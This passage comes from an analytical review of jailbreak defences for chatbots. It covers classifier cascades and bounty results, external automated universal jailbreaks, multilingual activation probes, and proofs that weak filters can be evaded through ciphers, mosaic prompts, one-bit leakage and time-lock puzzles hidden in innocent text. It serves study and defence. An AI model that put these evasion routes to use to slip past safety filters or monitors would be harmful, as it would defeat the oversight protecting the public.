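| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The counts are too small to rank the newer systems, and even the comparison between the oldest and the newest is uncertain. If those two were equally robust and their 14 vulnerabilities fell at random among the queries, the newest would have at most one about 15% of the time. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction less than 5% of the time, so the evidence for exchange classifiers as a group is stronger.

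For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. The rates do not adjust for these changes, which probably helped the attackers and so would make the newer systems look worse than they are. However, expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

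The savings are more certain. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it covers all flagged traffic, so the actual false-alarm rate may be slightly lower. The rate will be higher for biologists, whose questions resemble the forbidden ones much more than the average query does.

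One developer produced all these figures, in a few weapons-related subjects, and none is a separate result for low-resource languages. The figures also may not apply to broader guards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a deliberately wide biology classifier and refined it later. For Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin that still blocks some harmless work.

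### Tests from outside the company

Government testers in the United States and Britain examined several versions of the classifiers before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. In 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5.

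The method took months to develop, and the attack on Anthropic's system used about 660,000 queries from accounts that the company had exempted from bans. An ordinary attacker would probably have many accounts banned. UK AISI concludes that guards that check one conversation at a time will have difficulty stopping such attacks, and recommends that providers also look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Both companies have since added specific countermeasures.

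*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* comes from Anthropic, but most of the 28 jailbreaks it tests against the deployed exchange classifier came from experienced outsiders. Nineteen of the 28 use ciphers. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier when applied to 25 harmful biology requests on three Claude models. The UK institute's attack got past it 92% to 100% of the time and barely reduced the model's accuracy.

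One elaborate cipher also got past the classifier on 52% to 92% of the requests, depending on the model, but it reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third. Ciphers therefore remain a gap in coverage, though a smaller one than before. These rates count every exchange the classifier let through, including any in which the model refused or wrote nonsense, so they overstate the attacker's success.

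A developer can usually fix a specific vulnerability once someone has found it. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak that led to US export controls on the model in over 99% of cases. That figure is for a known technique and gives little indication of how well the classifier would block a new one.

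### Whether a probe can escape the coverage gap

A probe relies on the model's own processing of the text, whereas a separate guard has to interpret the text itself. In principle, a probe should therefore work wherever the model understands the request. If the model can't understand a request in Guaraní, the probe will miss it, but the model won't give a useful answer either. In the terms used earlier, S would contain all of U, so the gap would be empty.

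This depends on the model representing harm in a similar way in every form it can read. There is some support for that, since models often register harm in languages where they fail to refuse. The broadest test of a guard built on this idea is Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*. To find the most suitable layer of Llama 3.3 70B, they compared the activations for English sentences with those for translations:

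U-score = average similarity of a sentence to its own translation − average similarity to translations of other sentences.

They picked the layer with the highest score, much as LASA does with a similar measure, and trained a small classifier on its activations. For training, they translated or encoded 2,800 examples, using only about half of the 73 languages, a count that includes 20 ciphers and encodings.

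OMNIGUARD classified 86% of prompts correctly across the 53 natural languages and 73% across the 20 ciphers. In languages left out of its training, it averaged 82%, compared with 75% for a version of PolyGuard that the researchers had retrained on the same languages. OMNIGUARD also tended to be more accurate in languages where Llama was better at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, as one would expect if the classifier depended on the model's understanding.

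The averages somewhat overstate how well OMNIGUARD performs, because several of the test sets, like MultiJail, contain only harmful requests. On two translated sets that mix toxic and harmless text, it scored 77% and 75%, slightly below the original PolyGuard. Its accuracy on requests hidden in program code was close to chance until the researchers gave it a few examples, then rose to nearly 100%. A version for images caught only 0.4% of harmful requests written in Base64 inside a picture.

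Guards built on internal activations can work well on ordinary text too. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a guard that combines signals from several layers. It outperformed the leading open guards with 250 times fewer trainable parameters.

#### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Most tests of probes across languages use harmless requests that are easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. In the wax example, such a test might compare forbidden questions about tablecloths with questions about train times, and a probe could pass by reacting to topic or style. A harder test would compare the forbidden "How do I get wax out of a tablecloth?" with the permitted "How do I get wax into a mould?"

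In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes on English examples and ran both kinds of test in other languages. The table gives the AUC; random guessing scores 0.5.

| Language | Easy test, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard test, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard test, Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
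| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The coverage gap does not seem to affect the probe at all on the easy test, but on the hard test the probe separates harmful from harmless requests in Amharic hardly better than guessing. Balani and Panda conclude that Aziz and colleagues, who used easy comparisons, were too quick to treat the harm signal in low-resource languages as intact.

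Bad translation accounts for some of this, but probably not all. Requests survived translation into Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese and back about equally well, yet the AUC on Qwen fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Some of the harmless requests may also depend on English double meanings, such as "killing" a computer program, and a literal translation could make them sound truly harmful. The probes also had only English training examples, so a provider that added other languages, as Verma and colleagues did, could expect better results.

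Detecting harmful requests is difficult for reasons besides language. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that probes that separate harmful from harmless requests well in broad tests still confuse harmful requests with legitimate work on the same topic. Lowering the threshold to catch more harmful requests therefore also blocks more legitimate work.

#### Mixed languages and direct manipulation

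Probes failed most clearly on requests that switch between languages. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited probes on several open models and found that the probes scored close to chance on these requests. Retraining them on ten languages lowered the average AUC by only 0.006, so a shortage of examples in other languages was probably not the cause.

The audit also bears on Anthropic's argument that probes are harder to fool because attackers cannot easily control a model's internal activations. By altering the activations directly, Li and colleagues could reverse the probe's rankings in all ten configurations they tested, so that harmful requests scored below harmless ones. An outside attacker would have to do this by changing the text, which is much harder. The experiment therefore shows that the probe's scores are fragile, but not that anyone can exploit this through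 a chat window.

A weakness in the probe matters more when the probe is the first stage of a cascade. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that even a slightly weaker first stage could greatly help attackers if it was easier to fool. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in low-resource languages in general score lower than the same requests in English. If this holds for Swahili, many harmful Swahili requests will stay below a threshold that the provider set on English traffic and never reach the second stage.

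The provider could set a separate threshold for Swahili, using a few dozen labelled examples. It could also send every exchange in a weakly covered language straight to the second stage. If such languages made up 2% of traffic, the share of exchanges reaching the second stage would rise from 5.5% to about 7.4%, a manageable increase. The second-stage classifier would then have to judge the Swahili exchanges on its own.

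## What has been proved about filters weaker than the model

Every filter described so far misses some attacks or blocks many harmless requests. Better engineering may reduce both kinds of error, but several theoretical papers prove that, under certain assumptions, no filter can stop everything harmful and let everything else through. How much this matters depends on whether real chatbots meet those assumptions.

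### Answers in disguise

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses "censorship" for any mechanism that restricts a model's inputs or outputs to a permitted set of texts, P. Censorship is syntactic if it depends only on the wording, as with a list of banned slurs, and semantic if it depends on the meaning, as with a ban on instructions for tax fraud.

Their main theorem covers semantic filters that receive only the model's answer. It has two premises:

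1. The model can apply any reversible rewriting rule that the user describes to its answer before sending it.
2. If a text is forbidden, a rewritten version is forbidden too, provided the recipient knows how to reverse the rule.

The second premise is reasonable, since instructions for removing wax are still instructions when written in Morse code. The conclusion is that P must contain either every text up to the model's maximum length or none.

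To prove this, suppose the filter permits "The weather is lovely" and forbids the wax instructions. Some reversible rule swaps those two texts and leaves all others unchanged. The user may have asked the model to apply that rule, so the remark about the weather may encode the wax instructions, and the filter has to forbid it. The same argument applies to every other permitted text, so the filter has to forbid them all. Extra computing power doesn't help, because the filter still doesn't have the rule.

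The theorem sets a very demanding standard, since a filter must forbid any text that could carry a disguised meaning for someone. The rule in the proof would also be useless to an attacker, because writing it down requires already having the wax instructions. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers usually need a general rule, such as a cipher, that they can use without already knowing the answer. Most ciphers produce text that looks like nonsense, which a filter can refuse. Agreed code words, such as "snow" for wax, are a more practical threat because the answer remains readable.

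A guard that reads the whole conversation would normally learn the rule too. Glukhov and colleagues describe a possible workaround that uses a standard protocol for agreeing on a secret key through public messages alone. But a chatbot would probably need a code environment to do the arithmetic reliably. The provider runs that environment, so it could inspect the model's half of the secret.

### Programs that no filter can fully judge

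The paper's second argument concerns programs, which chatbots often write. It relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs do when they run. If some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, a program might run a long calculation and delete the user's files only if the calculation ends. To tell whether the program deletes the files, a filter would have to determine whether the calculation ends, which no algorithm can do for every calculation.

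Rice's theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real ones, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also does not rule out a filter that judges nearly all programs correctly and blocks the rest. The theorem has little bearing on translation, because a question in Zulu about wax contains no program. It matters more for ciphers when the user supplies a decoding program.

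Later papers extend this line of argument. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail between an AI agent and the computer that runs its programs. It proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones, and that any finite blacklist misses some dangerous programs. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem and considers "checkers" at every level, from filters on training data to network controls. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) tries to specify where exact judgment remains possible. It also notes that an exact filter can exist but require too much computation to run.

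### Harmless pieces

In Glukhov and colleagues' third argument, the attacker doesn't need to disguise anything. The attacker divides a forbidden task into permitted questions, asks them in separate conversations and combines the answers, a method they call a mosaic prompt. Their example is ransomware, whose individual functions can all be harmless. For the wax rule, an attacker could ask the three small questions from the grid disguise in separate conversations.

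Converting these questions to plain English doesn't help, because they are already in plain English and each is harmless. The main obstacle for the attacker is knowing how the pieces fit together, which may be the hardest part of a dangerous task.

Even an output filter that permits only the answers "yes" and "no" can leak a forbidden answer. The attacker asks the model to write the forbidden answer in binary and reveal one digit per conversation. An answer of 3,000 characters, at eight digits per character, would take 24,000 conversations, and the input filter would have to miss the request every time. So the only output filter that leaks nothing is one that always returns the same text, but a provider can make the leak very slow by limiting and monitoring accounts.

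Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat the problem as a matter of computer security and use tools such as access controls and user monitoring. They also suggest restricting a model to a fixed set of approved templates, which the provider can check in advance. An enciphered answer would almost never match an approved template, but the restriction would make the chatbot far less useful.

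### Requests locked behind a puzzle

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked what happens when the filter has less computing time than the model. The team includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. Their setting has three parts:

- a powerful model that gives harmful answers to some requests
- a filter that runs much faster than the model, and whose developers can send the model test requests but cannot inspect its internals
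- a source of innocent requests, varied enough to be unpredictable, which the filter must nearly always let through

The main result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning puzzles that someone can create quickly but nobody can solve quickly, even with many computers working in parallel. The standard example uses repeated squaring. Start with 3 and square it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 9, 4, 16, 25 and so on. To find the result of 1,000 squarings, a solver has to do them in order. The puzzle's creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut from number theory to show that 1,000 squarings give the same result as four, which is 25. Real puzzles use numbers so large that solvers cannot find the two factors. Mathematicians have not proved that every solver must do the squarings in order, but decades of experience support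 the assumption, at least for conventional computers.

The proof also requires a way to hide the puzzle in ordinary text. A text generator makes many random choices, such as whether to start a question with "Could you" or "Please". The attacker uses the digits of an encrypted message to make those choices. Because the digits look random, the result reads like any other output of the generator, but a reader who knows the generator can recover the digits from the words. A question about pruning roses could therefore contain a puzzle whose solution reveals the question about wax.

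The model in the proof recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and answers the wax question. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot reliably tell this question about roses from the innocent ones.

#### The exact claim

The formal theorem starts from any model M and any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests. It states that there is a modified model M′ and a way of producing disguised requests such that:

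1. M′ answers a disguised request almost exactly as M would answer the hidden one.
2. M′ behaves like M on nearly all innocent requests.
3. No filter that runs in time well below t^ε can distinguish disguised requests from innocent ones with more than a small advantage.

Here t is roughly the number of steps needed to solve the puzzle, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the paper doesn't specify. If t were a trillion and ε were one half, the theorem would cover filters that take far fewer than a million steps. Ball and colleagues argue that the assumption is realistic because Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters and the leading models are much larger. But a guard that uses a tenth or a hundredth of the model's computation may be too strong for the theorem to cover.

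The hidden message is also very short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the key size. A 2,048-bit key allows on the order of 11 bits, which is enough to select one of about 2,000 harmful requests that M′ already stores, but not to convey a new one.

The paper proves several related results. In the table, "any practical filter" means any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for feasible computation.

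| What the filter does | What the proof assumes | What the attacker and model share | Filters covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges requests | Repeated squaring is slow | No secret | Those much faster than the model |
| Judges requests | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | A secret key | Any practical filter |
| Judges requests | Public-key encryption is secure | The model's public key | Any practical filter |
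| Rewrites requests | An undetectable watermark can survive the rewriting | A secret key | Any practical filter |
| Judges answers | Repeated squaring is slow | No secret | Even some slower than the model |

In the last case, an answer looks harmless until someone solves a puzzle that reveals its harmful content. The chatbot's filter has only seconds to check the answer, while the recipient may be able to work on the puzzle for days. Unlike Glukhov and colleagues' theorem, this one doesn't require the recipient to know a secret rule.

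### Converting a locked request to plain English

A filter that converts a request to plain English and judges the copy is an algorithm that reads a request and returns a verdict, so the first theorem covers it if it is fast enough. The disguised request is already a plain English question about roses, so an accurate converter returns a question about roses and the guard approves it. No fast converter can be complete for every possible model.

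The result changes if the model receives the converted text instead of the original. The hidden digits depend on the exact wording, so a thorough paraphrase would scramble them. The result on rewriting applies only if the hidden pattern survives the rewriting, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot produce watermarks that survive every edit. Replacing the request with the converted text could therefore defeat this attack, while checking a converted copy and passing on the original would not. However, replacement would mean that honest users lose their original wording.

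### From a possible model to a real one

The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that any company's chatbot is one. An ordinary model doesn't look for encrypted digits in a question about roses. Ball and colleagues concede in the 2025 version that their model may seem contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography that seemed artificial have often preceded real attacks. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

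*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version, gives a better defence of the result. An outside body that imposes a filter may be unable to inspect the model behind it, so its filter would have to work for every model, including one that a dishonest developer has built to evade it. The theorem gives a regulator good reason not to rely on a fast filter alone. It is less worrying for a provider that trained its own model and has no reason to suspect a hidden decoding mode.

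An attacker who uses an ordinary chatbot has to explain in the conversation how to decode the request, as in the cipher attacks. The request then no longer looks like a harmless question, and a guard can block the explanation or stop the model from running a long computation on unreadable text. Current cipher attacks therefore lack the harmless appearance that the proof depends on.

The 2026 version adds experiments with 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of them in plain text and between 66% and 88% in five encodings. ShieldGemma, a smaller guard, missed 79% in plain text and between 78% and 92% when encoded. Ball and colleagues present this as support for the theory, but the conversations they gave the guards also contained the decoded request in plain text, so the guards needed no extra computation to read it. The experiment shows that these guards are weak, but it doesn't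 test the compute gap between guard and model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger commercial model, the paper gives two successful examples and no success rate.

### Which defences escape the proofs

The next table compares possible defences against the three main routes. "Outside" means the defence breaks an assumption of the argument, so the argument does not rule it out.

| Defence | Disguised answers (Glukhov and colleagues) | Harmless pieces (Glukhov and colleagues) | Locked requests (Ball and colleagues) |
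|---|---|---|---|
| A guard with as much computing time as the model | No effect | No effect | Outside |
| A probe on the model's internal state | Outside | No effect | Outside |
| A guard that judges the request and answer together | Outside | No effect | Outside, unless the answer is locked too |
| Refusing text that the guard cannot decode | Raises the attacker's costs | No effect | No effect |
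| Giving the model a paraphrased request | No effect | No effect | Outside, unless the hidden message survives |
| Limits and monitoring across conversations | No effect | Raises the attacker's costs | No effect |

A defence that a theorem does not cover may still fail. When Huang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard itself, the guards were as capable as the model but still missed most of the ciphers. In *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) exclude methods that read internal states from their analysis because they doubt that such methods can offer clear guarantees. They also acknowledge that their undecidability result concerns edge cases that attackers may not be able to find reliably. A probe has one clear advantage against locked requests, because the model in the proof has to recover the hidden request before answering it, and the probe could check the request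 then.

Ball and colleagues' theorem supports the claim, made in lecture notes from MIT (2026), that input filtering alone cannot be enough if the filter uses substantially less computation than the model. The theorem concerns the time spent on each request, not a company's overall budget, and it doesn't prove that an equally powerful filter would be enough. Ball and colleagues' own conclusion, that the resources spent on safety must match or exceed those spent on capability, is broader than the theorem supports.

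A cascade saves money by running an expensive guard only on requests that a cheap first stage flags. If the first stage reads only the text, it cannot pick out locked requests, so the provider would have to run the expensive guard on every request. A first stage that reads the model's internal state avoids this problem because it uses computation the model has already done.
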